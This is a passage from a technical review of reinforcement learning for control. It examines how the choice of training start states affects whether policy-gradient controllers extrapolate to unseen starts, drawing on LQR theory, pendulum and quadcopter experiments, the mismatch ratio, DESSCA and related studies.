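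**A system that swaps.** Now let $A$ swap the two coordinates. The first episode goes from $e_1$ to $e_2$ and back, so it includes an action taken at $e_2$. The same step of size 1/4 gives

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+K=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

From the training start $e_1$, the system now reaches zero in one step. From $e_2$ it moves to $0.5e_1$ and then to zero, so the squared error after one step has dropped from 1 to 0.25. The controller improved from $e_2$, even though training never started there, because the uncontrolled system passed through $e_2$ after starting from $e_1$.

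Training explores this way only while the controller is still bad. Once the controller sends $e_1$ straight to zero, episodes no longer visit $e_2$, so the gradient is zero and the improvement stops.

### Proposition 1: no extrapolation without exploration

The first example is a case of a general rule. Let $X$ be the set of all states that training visits before the end of an episode, from every training start and under every intermediate controller. If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every state in $X$, then the controller never applies an action along $v$ during training (Proposition 1). If training never leaves the span of its starts, the optimality measure equals the baseline's.

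The proof uses the fact that each term of the gradient ends in $x_h^\top$ for some visited state $x_h$. Since $v$ is orthogonal to every visited state, multiplying the gradient by $v$ gives zero. Training starts at $K=0$ and adds only multiples of such gradients, so $Kv$ stays zero.

The same structure appears when actions carry a penalty. Nguyen and Cui (2026), in *Parallel Policy-Gradient Method for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers*, derive the LQR gradient for endless episodes as

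$$\nabla J=2\bigl[(R+B^\top P_KB)K-B^\top P_KA\bigr]\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}x_kx_k^\top$$

where $P_K$ summarises the future cost under the current controller, and the action is now $-Kx$. The training start enters the formula only through the sum over visited states. A direction missing from that sum gets no update, whatever the penalties are.

Some systems also never explore, whichever starts an engineer chooses (Proposition 1). When $A$ and $B$ are the identity, in any number of dimensions, $E_{\text{opt}}$ stays at 1 and $E_{\text{cost}}$ at $H$ for every set of starts that does not span the space. The only remedy for such a system is to train from starts that span the space.

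The result depends on starting from the zero controller, since a different initial controller would keep its initial action along $v$. It also depends on the controller being linear, since training can change a neural network's actions, for better or worse, even in states that no episode visits.

### Proposition 2: a system that visits every direction

Razin and colleagues then extend the swap to $D$ coordinates. Their matrix $A$ moves $e_1$ to $e_2$, $e_2$ to $e_3$ and so on, and $e_D$ back to $e_1$. Training uses the single start $e_1$, and the episode length $H$ is a multiple of $D$. With a step size of $1/(H^2/D+H)$, policy gradient reaches the minimum training cost after one step, and

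$$\frac{E_{\text{opt}}(K)}{E_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{no-ext}})}\le\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

The same bound holds for the cost measure. In the two-coordinate swap it comes to 4/16, exactly the 0.25 of the worked example.

The proof shows that the step multiplies the error from $e_d$ by $2(d-1)/(H+D)$. With five coordinates and five-step episodes, the remaining fractions for $e_2$ to $e_5$ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The directions visited last improve least, because an action late in the episode affects fewer later states. Averaging the squares of these fractions gives an optimality ratio of 0.30, well under the bound of 0.64. With 40-step episodes, the ratio falls to about 0.015, because the system goes round the cycle eight times and the differences between early and late visits matter less.

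Longer episodes may improve extrapolation from the same starts, but they can also make training unstable. With five coordinates, Razin and colleagues could not train controllers consistently once episodes were much longer than eight steps.

Step size also matters. In the swap example, following the gradient in very small steps makes the squared error from $e_2$ settle at about 0.57 instead of 0.25. As control from $e_1$ improves, the state reaches the $e_2$ direction with less magnitude, so the controller learns less about that direction from later steps. The guarantee in Proposition 2 comes from making the whole correction while the system is still exploring fully.

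Changing the cost can change extrapolation even when the starts stay the same. Suppose the cost counts only the first coordinate. Each trip round the cycle then incurs a cost once, when the state returns to $e_1$, and every action on the trip contributes equally to it. Razin and colleagues show that in this case one suitable step gives perfect extrapolation, even with short episodes.

### The trained controller is not the smallest one

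In ordinary linear regression with more parameters than data, gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Researchers often use this fact to explain why such training generalises. In control, however, policy gradient can find a solution with a larger norm. Razin and colleagues prove that the smallest controller with minimum training cost is $K_{\text{no-ext}}$, which does nothing in unseen directions. In the swap example, its squared norm is 1, while policy gradient finds a controller with a squared norm of 1.25. The extra 0.25 comes from the useful action at $e_2$.

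Penalising large parameters, a common remedy for overfitting, therefore does not help extrapolation in this setting. Among the controllers that solve the training starts, such a penalty favours the baseline, which does not extrapolate at all.

Perfect demonstrations may teach a controller too little about unseen starts. In the swap example, an expert sends $e_1$ straight to zero, so the recording contains no action at $e_2$. Fitting a linear controller to that recording by gradient descent from zero gives $K_{\text{no-ext}}$. Policy gradient does better from $e_2$ because its initial controller fails to send $e_1$ to zero, and the state reaches $e_2$ during training.

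Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity. If it does, knowing that measure would help predict behaviour from unseen starts.

### Random systems

The shift system was designed to produce exploration, so Razin and colleagues also study a typical system. They draw the entries of $A$ independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt D$. With such a matrix, the first $D$ states of an uncontrolled episode from almost any start span the whole space with probability one. Proposition 1 therefore no longer rules out extrapolation.

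Theorem 1 proves that some extrapolation does take place, for a single unit-length training start or a set of orthonormal ones (unit-length and mutually at right angles). After one step of policy gradient, with episodes of at least two steps,

$$\frac{\mathbb E_A\bigl[E_{\text{opt}}(K^{(2)})\bigr]}{\mathbb E_A\bigl[E_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{no-ext}})\bigr]}\le 1-\eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{D}$$

Here $K^{(2)}$ is the controller after that step, and the step size $\eta$ must be at most $1/\bigl(4DH(H-1)(4H-1)!!\bigr)$. The double factorial $(4H-1)!!$ is the product of all odd numbers up to $4H-1$. A second part of the theorem gives a similar guarantee, a quarter as strong for a given step size, that holds with high probability for a single random system when $D$ is large enough.

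The most severe of the four limitations the paper lists is the double factorial, which grows so fast that the permitted steps are tiny. With five coordinates and two-step episodes, the guaranteed reduction in error is at most one part in 10,500. With five-step episodes, it is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. For 90% confidence with one start and two-step episodes, the high-probability version requires at least 12,601 coordinates.

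The theorem also covers only the first step of training, so it does not show where training ends up. It applies only to the optimality measure and proves nothing about the cost of the whole episode. It also assumes a Gaussian $A$, whereas the matrices of real machines have a fixed structure, such as position changing with velocity. Theorem 1 is best read as a proof that the effect exists in random systems, and experiments are needed to show that the effect is large.

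### Experiments on linear systems

Razin and colleagues trained linear controllers on three kinds of system, with five coordinates and five-step episodes. They started training episodes from some of the directions $e_1$ to $e_5$ and test episodes from the rest, and ran each set-up with 20 random seeds. The median training cost was within $10^{-8}$ of the minimum in every set-up, so any difference between systems came only from the unseen starts.

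The results agreed with the theory. Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate at all, while those for the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially, though not perfectly. Training took 100,000 small steps, so the effect does not depend on the one large step in Proposition 2 or the one tiny step in Theorem 1. Lengthening the episodes to eight steps improved extrapolation, as Proposition 2 suggests. The overall pattern was the same with 40 coordinates.

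Two findings remain unexplained. Random systems often extrapolated less than the shift system, even though both visit every direction, and extrapolation was significantly better when $B$ and $Q$ were random as well as $A$. Extrapolation evidently depends on more than whether a system visits a direction, and the theory does not yet predict how much each visit improves it.

### A pendulum that extrapolates almost perfectly

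The next experiments use neural network controllers and non-linear systems, which the proofs do not cover. In the first, a controller must hold a simulated pendulum upright by applying a torque. Razin and colleagues trained the controller from two starts, at rest about 29 degrees to either side of upright. They tested it from five lower positions, including hanging straight down and both horizontal positions.

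After five simulated seconds, all five test runs ended within about 2.5 degrees of upright. The controller came from the median of five training runs, ranked by how well they extrapolated. The equations put no limit on the torque, which makes the task easier than the usual version, where a weak motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it.

To show that the training score did not force this outcome, they trained a second network with an added incentive to bring the lower starts to the hanging position. This network also balanced the pendulum from both training starts, but from the five test starts it left the pendulum hanging. Training was therefore underdetermined here as well, and ordinary policy gradient happened to find a solution that extrapolated.

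Exploration plausibly explains why training carries over to unseen starts. A newly initialised network outputs a torque near zero, so in the first episodes the pendulum falls from its training starts through the positions where the tests begin. It is moving when it passes through them, whereas the test runs begin at rest. The network must therefore have applied what it learned at one speed to another, which the linear theory does not describe.

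### A quadcopter that often keeps moving

The quadcopter starts in the main experiment were also lower than the training starts, and an uncontrolled drone falls toward them. Before training, the network sets each motor to about half its maximum speed. Under the simulator's constants, this lifts only 56% of the drone's weight, so the drone sinks. If it starts level at 0.75 metres, it is falling at about 1.5 metres per second when it passes 0.5 metres.

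Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation as near-perfect for both the pendulum and the quadcopter. This is fair for the pendulum but too generous for the quadcopter, since one of its five flights ended in a fall. Their measure divides the quadcopter's excess cost by that of a controller deliberately trained to take unseen starts to height zero. All five of that controller's test flights ended within 0.04 metres of zero height, and its excess cost is so large that a single fall barely raises the ratio.

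A further experiment used the same seven training starts and added five test starts at a height of 0.25 metres. The paper reports that extrapolation weakens with distance but is "still highly non-trivial". In all five flights, the drone climbed towards the target but failed to stay there. Its final heights look reasonable, between 0.70 and 1.14 metres, but it was still falling at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second. An untrained drone falling from 0.75 metres passes through 0.25 metres, so visiting that height during training was not enough for the controller to succeed from there.

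The last experiment moved the test starts sideways. Four training starts were at a height of 0.5 metres, each displaced by 0.5 metres in a different horizontal direction, and a fifth was at the target. The test starts, all at a height of 0.5 metres, ranged from directly below the target to 1.25 metres to one side.

| Sideways distance of test start, m | Final distance from target, m | Final speed, m/s | Final pitch, degrees |
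|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 31 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 69 |

The distances and speeds follow from the final states reported in the paper. The drone got close to the target from every start, even from more than twice as far away as in training. It did not hover there, and in the three flights with the highest final speeds it would soon have moved away again. The highest final speed came from the start directly below the target, which one would expect to be the easiest because it is at the centre of the four displaced training starts.

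The cost function partly hides this because it gives speed a low weight, so a speed of 3.6 metres per second adds only as much cost as a position error of 0.36 metres.

The results of these sideways tests are also hard to explain by exploration. An uncontrolled, level drone falls straight down, so it never visits the farther test starts. Razin and colleagues take the result as a sign that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than whether an episode passes through a given state. One candidate would treat states as similar when they require similar actions, but no theory yet supports such a measure.

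Any measure of the coverage reached from a set of starting states should account for the initial network. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) points out that an untrained network determines the first data used in training, and that its architecture may affect how widely it explores. The same starts could therefore lead to different coverage with a different network.

### Choosing a start by where it leads

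For a linear system with known $A$, the theory suggests that an engineer could check before training how much of the state space the first episode will explore. Starting from $x_0$, the episode visits $x_0$, $Ax_0$, $A^2x_0$ and so on, and the check is to count how many of these states are linearly independent.

The following example is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let $B$ be the identity again, and let

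$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The uncontrolled system stays at $(1,0)$ if it starts there, so training never explores the second coordinate. If it starts at $(1,1)$, it moves to $(1,\tfrac12)$, which points in a new direction, so one episode explores both coordinates. This makes $(1,1)$ the better start for exploration.

Running the training shows that the criterion is incomplete. The table gives the squared error one step after starting in the direction at right angles to the training start, with two-step episodes and a step size of 0.1.

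| Training starts | Directions explored | Error without extrapolation | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 2 | none left out | 0 |

Training from $(1,0)$ leaves a smaller error than training from $(1,1)$, even though only training from $(1,1)$ extrapolates, cutting the error by about 15%. This is because training from $(1,0)$ corrects the coordinate that would never decay by itself and leaves out only the one that halves at every step anyway. A rule for choosing starts should therefore account for how much harm an unexplored direction can do, as well as how many directions a start reaches. Comparing different starts by their ratio to the baseline can also mislead, because the baseline changes with the start.

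When a second start is practical, training from both works better here than training from either one alone. Extrapolating to unseen starts is useful mainly when the starting states can't be covered directly, because resets take too much effort or the state has too many coordinates.

### The hypothesis about informed selection

Razin and colleagues conclude by hypothesizing that methods that detect which starts improve extrapolation, and include them in training, could greatly improve control in practice. They propose no such method, and none of their experiments compares a deliberate choice of starts with an arbitrary one. Their conference slides list algorithms for selecting starts only as a potential practical application.

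The closest later evidence comes from Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They train agents on a limited set of tasks, such as grid-world mazes with particular doorways and goals, and test them on new ones. If the agent can see everything that matters about the maze, a new maze is formally a new starting state. Some of these states are unreachable, meaning no sequence of actions from the training starts can lead to them.

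A small example shows why exploration might help even there. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each training start has its own background colour, so the colour alone predicts the right move, and a network can learn to rely on it. If the agent first wanders to the other ends, it sees every end with every colour, and only the position predicts the right move. The test uses an unseen white background. In Proposition 1, a linear controller learns nothing about directions it does not visit, but a neural network can benefit because exploration changes which features of the state the network relies on.

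Explore-Go begins each training episode with a phase of pure exploration, and ordinary training then starts from wherever the agent has ended up. The 2024 paper *Explore-Go* describes this as artificially increasing the number of starting states. The method improved results on unseen tasks with several training algorithms, in grid worlds, simulated robots and a first-person video game.

When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to the data of an agent that learns by estimating future rewards, the data covered more states and the agent's results in unseen mazes improved slightly, but its estimates became less accurate. Explore-Go kept the estimates accurate and improved the results much more. The researchers caution that this comparison does not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. The results suggest that having the agent practise the task from new states is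 more useful than merely recording visits to them.

Explore-Go supports the general link between exploration during training and performance from unseen starts, but it uses whatever states its exploration phase reaches instead of selecting among them. Most of its tasks also involve reaching a goal, which leaves more room for error than keeping a drone in the air.

Other recent work bears less directly on unseen starts. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a four-stage task in which an agent that fails at control does not reach the later stages. A small network did better when its training episodes temporarily started from all four stages than when they always started from the first. All the tests began at the first stage, so this is evidence that the choice of starts affects learning, but not that it improves control from unseen starts. Ger and Barak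 (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, leave actions unpenalised, as Razin and colleagues do, and extend the analysis of training to controllers with memory. They draw starts uniformly from a square of positions and velocities, which spans the space, so there is no unseen direction to test.

A direct test would train two controllers with the same number of starts and the same amount of computation. One would train from starts chosen by how widely the system travels from them, the other from starts chosen at random, and both would then be tested on the same unseen starts. None of these papers makes that comparison, so the hypothesis remains untested. Running the test on a quadcopter or a robot arm would first require a workable measure of exploration. The simplest candidate is how evenly training covers the states the system may visit.

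## Spreading starts over the states the system may visit

Exploration depends on which states training reaches, while coverage also depends on how fully and evenly those states fill the region that matters in use. If a drone passes through a height of 0.25 metres once in 10,000 steps, training has explored that height but barely covered it. In the LQR problems of the previous section, a few visits to a direction could correct the controller there, because one matrix determines the action in every state. A neural network that learns from noisy samples usually needs many more visits.

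The standard way to improve coverage is exploring starts, in which the training program draws each start at random, usually with equal probability, from the system's whole operating range. The theoretical case for broad starts dates from 2002 and does not depend on neural networks.

### Why training only from the deployment starts can stall

Kakade and Langford (2002) showed in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that training only from the states where a controller will start in deployment can fail. Policy gradient methods weight each state by how often the current controller visits it, so a rarely visited state adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if the task cannot succeed without a better action there.

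Their first example is a row of 50 states with the goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two of the three actions move left and one moves right. Starting from the left-hand end, a controller that picks actions at random needs $3(2^{50}-50-1)$ steps on average to reach the goal, or about 3.4 million billion. Until it gets there, every sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. If episodes instead start with equal probability in any of the 49 states other than the goal, one in 49 begins next to the goal, and a third of those reach it with their first action. This happens about once in 147 episodes, and training can work back along the row from there.

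Their second example has just two states, and the controller initially spends 20% of its time in the second. As training improves its behaviour in the first state, it stays there longer, until it spends only about one ten-millionth of its time in the second. It then learns almost nothing about the second state, and the reward plateaus for a long time.

### The mismatch ratio

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to train from a broader distribution, $\mu$, even when the deployment distribution is $\rho$, and they bounded the loss that remains. Their argument uses rewards, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. $V^\pi(\rho)$ is the average total reward of controller $\pi$ from starts drawn from $\rho$, and $V^*(\rho)$ is the best achievable. $d^\pi_\rho(s)$ is the share of time the controller spends in state $s$, with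 later steps likewise discounted, and $d^*_\rho(s)$ is that share for an optimal controller. $G_\pi(s)$, which is never negative, is the most that $\pi$ could gain by changing a single action in state $s$.

The total loss under deployment starts is at most the sum of these possible gains over the states that an optimal controller visits:

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*_\rho(s)\,G_\pi(s)$$

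Training from $\mu$ only makes the gains small on average over the states that the trained controller itself visits:

$$\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\,G_\pi(s)\le\varepsilon$$

Swapping one set of weights for the other multiplies the sum by at most the largest ratio between them. Every episode includes its own start, so $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. This gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^*_\rho(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

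The last factor, the mismatch ratio, is large if an optimal controller spends much of its time in some state from which training seldom starts. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) turned this argument into a guarantee for policy gradient in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. The number of training steps that is enough for the guarantee to hold grows with the square of the ratio.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that such a ratio is finite only if the training distribution gives some probability to every state that matters, and that it is at most the number of states when starts are uniform. To see how it behaves in between, suppose a system has 100 states and an optimal controller spends equal time in 20 of them.

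| Training starts | Mismatch ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the 20 relevant states | 1 | 1 |
| Even over all 100 states | 5 | 25 |
| 90% on ten relevant states, 10% even over the other 90 | 45 | 2,025 |
| Only ten of the relevant states | infinite | no guarantee |

Drawing a small share of starts from a broad range of states turns an infinite ratio into a finite one. Ideally, training would start in the states where an optimal controller spends its time, but an engineer can't know these exactly in advance. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where such a controller tends to go.

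#### How far to trust the bound

The guarantee is useful for comparing start distributions, but it is much too loose to predict training times. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a ratio of 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 58 trillion steps to come within 1% of the highest possible reward.

It also assumes exact gradients, the same dynamics in training and use, and a controller that stores separate action probabilities for each of a finite number of states. A neural network shares parameters across states, so it may do better than the bound in rarely visited states, or may be unable to improve its actions in one state without worsening them in another.

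Ordinary policy gradient unavoidably depends on coverage to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of 1,002 states in which one action out of four moves towards the reward. If training always starts at the end farthest from the reward, and the controller chooses the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-119}$ even though the controller is far from optimal. A gradient near zero can therefore mean that the controller is good, or that it never reaches the states where it could improve.

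Other algorithms depend less on the starting states. Natural policy gradient rescales each update so that learning is not slower in rarely visited states. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, whatever the mismatch ratio. That is at most 2,000 steps in the numerical example above. But an exact gradient contains accurate information about states that the system hardly ever visits. When the program has to estimate that information from episodes, the guarantee again depends on coverage.

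#### Broad starts do not make up for a limited controller

Kakade and Langford warn that the best controller for broad starts may perform poorly from the deployment starts if the controller can represent only some behaviours. A small network may become less accurate in common states as it learns to handle rare ones. This may partly explain why Reda and colleagues' walking robots scored lower with broader starts. Kakade and Langford propose mixing the deployment and broad distributions. If half of the starts come from each, the mismatch ratio at most doubles, and common starts keep a large share of the training.

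Recent theoretical results are less encouraging for limited controllers. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews policy search by dynamic programming, a classical method that uses resets to learn the last action of an episode first and then works backwards. The method's guarantee requires resets that cover the relevant states and a condition called policy completeness. Roughly, this condition means that if a controller in the available set can be improved, the set must also contain the improved version.

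*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the second condition matters even when coverage is good. In its example tasks, the coverage ratio over all available controllers is only 6. Without policy completeness, a deterministic learning algorithm that must choose from those controllers can still need a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length.

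*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) proves that learning can take exponentially many samples in the episode length, even when the available set contains an optimal controller. If the resets meet a stricter coverage condition, the number of samples can still be exponential in the square root of the length. For episodes of 100 steps, the exponent is then proportional to 10 instead of 100. These are worst cases built to defeat every algorithm, and learning on real machines may be far easier. But they rule out a general theorem that broad starts alone make training efficient.

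### Why uniform starts do not give uniform coverage

The mismatch ratio in its final form includes only the starting states, but a network learns from every state in an episode. The dynamics move the system away from its start, usually towards some states more than others. Schenke and Wallscheid point out that the system often visits states near attractive resting points and rarely visits those near operating limits, where a safety shutdown cuts episodes short.

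This effect can be strong. For example, suppose a system has one state variable, between −1 and 1, that halves at every step. If starts are uniform over that range and each episode contains five states, half of all visited states lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range. Only a tenth lie in the outer half of the range, beyond ±0.5.

Choosing the starting states deliberately only partly solves the coverage problem. Even if every episode starts beyond ±0.5, its other four states fall within ±0.5, so the outer half of the range gets only a fifth of the visits. Shorter episodes would raise that share, but longer episodes improved extrapolation in the LQR experiments, so an engineer cannot choose episode length for coverage alone.

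### DESSCA: start where visits fall short

Schenke and Wallscheid's method, density estimation-based state-space coverage acceleration (DESSCA), uses the record of visited states to choose the next start. Before training, the engineer specifies a target density $c^*(x)$, which describes how often training should visit each state $x$. It can be uniform, or it can favour the normal operating range and exclude impossible states. The program then repeats three steps:

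1. Estimate the density of the states visited so far.
2. Find the state where this estimate falls furthest below the target.
3. Train for one episode from that state and add the states it visits to the record.

The first step uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each visited state and adds the bumps together. For one state variable the estimate is

$$\hat c(x)=\frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\right)$$

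where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the visited states, $g$ is the shape of the bump and $b$ is its width. Schenke and Wallscheid use a Gaussian bump and a width of 0.1, after rescaling every state variable to run from −1 to 1. The next start is the state that maximises $c^*(x)-\hat c(x)$.

In an example with the halving system, the target density is 0.5 everywhere and the first two episodes start at 0.8 and −0.8. They visit ±0.8, ±0.4, ±0.2, ±0.1 and ±0.05. The estimated density is about 1.30 at zero, 0.40 at 0.8, 0.11 at 0.6 and 0.05 at 1. The estimate falls furthest below the target at the two ends, so the third episode starts at 1 or −1.

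With several state variables, the shortfall can have many peaks. Schenke and Wallscheid search for the highest one with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial points through the state space, guided by the best values found so far. The program can also discard old visits so that a region becomes eligible again, because a controller may lose the ability to handle a region it has not visited for a long time.

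Many exploration methods instead add a bonus to the reward when the controller visits rare states. The bonus changes the task, so the controller may keep steering toward unusual states when it should be controlling the machine. DESSCA leaves the reward unchanged. It also tolerates imprecise resets, because it records the state the system actually reached rather than the one requested.

### What DESSCA improved

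Schenke and Wallscheid trained 50 controllers with uniform random starts and 50 with DESSCA on each of three simulated tasks. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In cartpole, a moving cart has to balance a pole. In the third task, the controller has to make the currents in an electric motor follow changing reference values. The table gives results as a percentage of the theoretical maximum and their spread as the interquartile range, which is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the results.

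| Task | Median, random starts, % | Median, DESSCA, % | Spread, random starts, points | Spread, DESSCA, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.9 | 92.2 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| Cartpole | 77.7 | 77.3 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Motor current | 79.6 | 88.3 | 9.2 | 1.7 |

On the motor task, the narrower spread may matter as much as the higher median, because an engineer who trains a single controller has a much better chance of getting a good one. DESSCA made little difference to the median on the other two tasks.

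The paper reports a statistically significant improvement in the mean on all three tasks, but the evidence for mountain car and cartpole is weaker than that suggests. Each controller on those two tasks ran 1,000 test episodes. The reported confidence intervals are so narrow that the calculation probably treated all 50,000 episodes as independent, although episodes from the same controller share its strengths and faults. The motor comparison avoids this problem because each controller ran one long test. Schenke and Wallscheid also consider the cartpole result unconvincing.

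They suspect that the motor benefited because it has to follow changing references. Its state consists of two currents, the speed, the rotor angle and two reference currents. The controller can change the actual currents but not the references. If the references stay constant during a training episode, only the choice of starting state can vary them.

That cannot be the whole explanation, since uniform random starts vary the references too. Shutdowns may also contribute. A motor that starts near its current limit may exceed it after a few steps, so the episode adds few samples from the region where control is hardest. DESSCA would respond to the shortfall by starting more episodes there. The tests also differ. The motor's test lasts 190,500 steps and moves through many operating points in sequence, so a weakness anywhere in the range lowers the score. The cartpole controllers probably encounter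 most of the relevant states in training with either method of choosing starts.

Separating these explanations would require a further experiment, such as comparing random starts with DESSCA on a motor with fixed references, and then again with the shutdowns removed. Schenke and Wallscheid ran all their tests in simulation, so the tests also don't show whether the gain would hold with slow and inexact resets on a real motor.

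### Bridges worse than the existing ones

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) applies broad starts to maintenance decisions. Each year, the controller chooses to do nothing or to maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace a steel bridge's girders. The state is the proportion of girders in each of four conditions, from good to severely deteriorated.

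In Moayyedi and Yang's simulation, deterioration is deterministic, so a given controller that starts with a new bridge produces the same sequence of states every time, and most combinations of conditions never occur. Real bridges vary much more, so Moayyedi and Yang start each episode from a random condition. They fitted a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one, to data from 222 bridges in Oregon.

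| Condition | Average share in the 222 bridges, % | Average share in training starts, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 63.5 | 42.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 (worst) | about 0 | 11.2 |

The fitted distribution matches the existing bridges poorly, but Moayyedi and Yang regard this as an advantage because it prepares the controller for future deterioration. The mismatch is even larger than the averages show, because the fitted parameters are so small that a typical draw puts almost all the girders in one condition. About one in nine simulated bridges starts with most of its girders in the worst condition, and no bridge in the data comes close to that.

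The trained controller reduces to a single rule for choosing between yearly maintenance and repair. It costs 1,591 units per girder element over the simulated period, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for two conventional methods. The test starts come from the same Dirichlet distribution as the training starts, so the result shows that a controller trained from broad starts can work well across them. But Moayyedi and Yang do not compare this training with training from new bridges only or from the 222 actual conditions. How much the broad starts contributed, and whether they worsen performance on ordinary bridges, remains unknown.

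The mismatch ratio implies that the badly deteriorated starting states matter only if bridges reach that condition. An optimal controller that begins with today's bridges and repairs them in time would rarely let them get that bad. The extra starting states guard against neglect or an inaccurate deterioration model.

### Too many states, and many of them useless

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the quadcopter's twelve variables into ten intervals gives a trillion combinations. At 0.02 seconds per step, visiting each once would take more than 600 years of flight.

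DESSCA has the same problem in two ways. First, its density estimate stops being informative. A bump that extends 0.1 in each direction covers about a tenth of the range of one variable, but only a trillionth of a twelve-dimensional space, so nearly every candidate start looks equally unvisited. Second, the search takes a lot of computation. In the motor task, the settings allow up to 60 trial points and 65 rounds of search for each start, and the record holds up to 100,000 states, so choosing one start can take about 390 million bump calculations. Schenke and Wallscheid acknowledge this and suggest updating the estimate gradually instead of recalculating it.

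Many combinations are also impossible or hopeless. For example, if a program independently chooses the height, tilt and joint angles of a humanoid robot that must learn to stand up after a fall, most results will have a limb passing through the floor or the body hanging in the air. It is better to drop a limp simulated robot from many poses and record the postures in which it comes to rest. This excludes impossible postures, although common ways of landing will dominate the sample unless the program rebalances it.

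DESSCA can exclude such states through its target density, but only if the engineer knows where they are. For cartpole, Schenke and Wallscheid limited the starting speed according to the cart's distance from the end of the track, so that the controller still had a chance to stop the cart. They leave open how to adapt the target when the limits are unknown.

Finally, a feasible state may still be irrelevant. If an optimal controller visits only one state in a thousand, and visits those equally often, uniform starts give a mismatch ratio of 1,000, while starts confined to those states give 1. Uniform starts are a sensible default when nobody knows which states matter, but they become wasteful as people learn which ones do.

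### Covering what the controller distinguishes

Training need not cover every physical state if the controller treats many of them alike. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this for controllers that score each action by a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and action. For the part of the loss that comes from limited data, they replace the mismatch ratio with a number that measures how well training covers the directions in feature space. Some set of at most $d^2$ state-action pairs keeps this number at or below $d$. With twelve features, 144 well-chosen pairs keep it at or below 12, even if there are infinitely many states. The engineer can find these pairs from the features alone, without knowing the dynamics or the optimal controller. But if the features cannot express the true value of actions, more data will not remove all of the error.

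*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies the same idea when training and deployment starts do not overlap. It uses a version of the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent doesn't know its position and observes only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. Training starts are within three steps of the goal, which allows 24 starting squares. The test starts are up to 50 steps away.

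The agent bases each move on its most recent moves and the warm or cold signals that followed them. Remembering one or two steps wasn't enough to work out the direction of the goal, and four steps worked best. With longer memories, the agent met sequences in the distant tests that it had never met in training, and then it moved at random. The best version made more mistakes when it started farther from the goal, but no more per unit of distance.

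Memory length matters because each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight, for four moves and two signals. In Mustakim and Lehnert's bound on the test loss, the part due to unfamiliar situations is proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of abstract states, meaning the situations that the controller distinguishes, and $T$ is the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, this fraction is below 1% for ten abstract states and about 91% for 10,000. Too few abstract states cause a different loss, because the controller can no longer tell apart situations that require different actions. The formula rests on a strong assumption about how visits vary between training and testing, so its exact values matter less than the trade-off.

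The choice of starts still matters when the abstraction is small. In another of their examples, a sign at the start tells the agent whether the goal is to its left or right. Two training starts, one on each side of the goal, are enough for it to succeed from any distance. If both are on the same side, it never learns what the other sign means, so it fails from every start on the other side. Adding more starts on the same side would not help, however far apart they were.

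In practice, it is hard to know which states a controller distinguishes. Mustakim and Lehnert specify the abstraction themselves and compute the hot-and-cold agent's moves from the true positions, so their experiment does not show that training would discover the abstraction or the moves. They leave that question to future work, and training may not discover them. Razin and colleagues' quadcopter controller, for example, fell from only one of two nearly mirror-image starts, so it evidently did not treat them as equivalent.

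## Choosing starts the controller can make progress from

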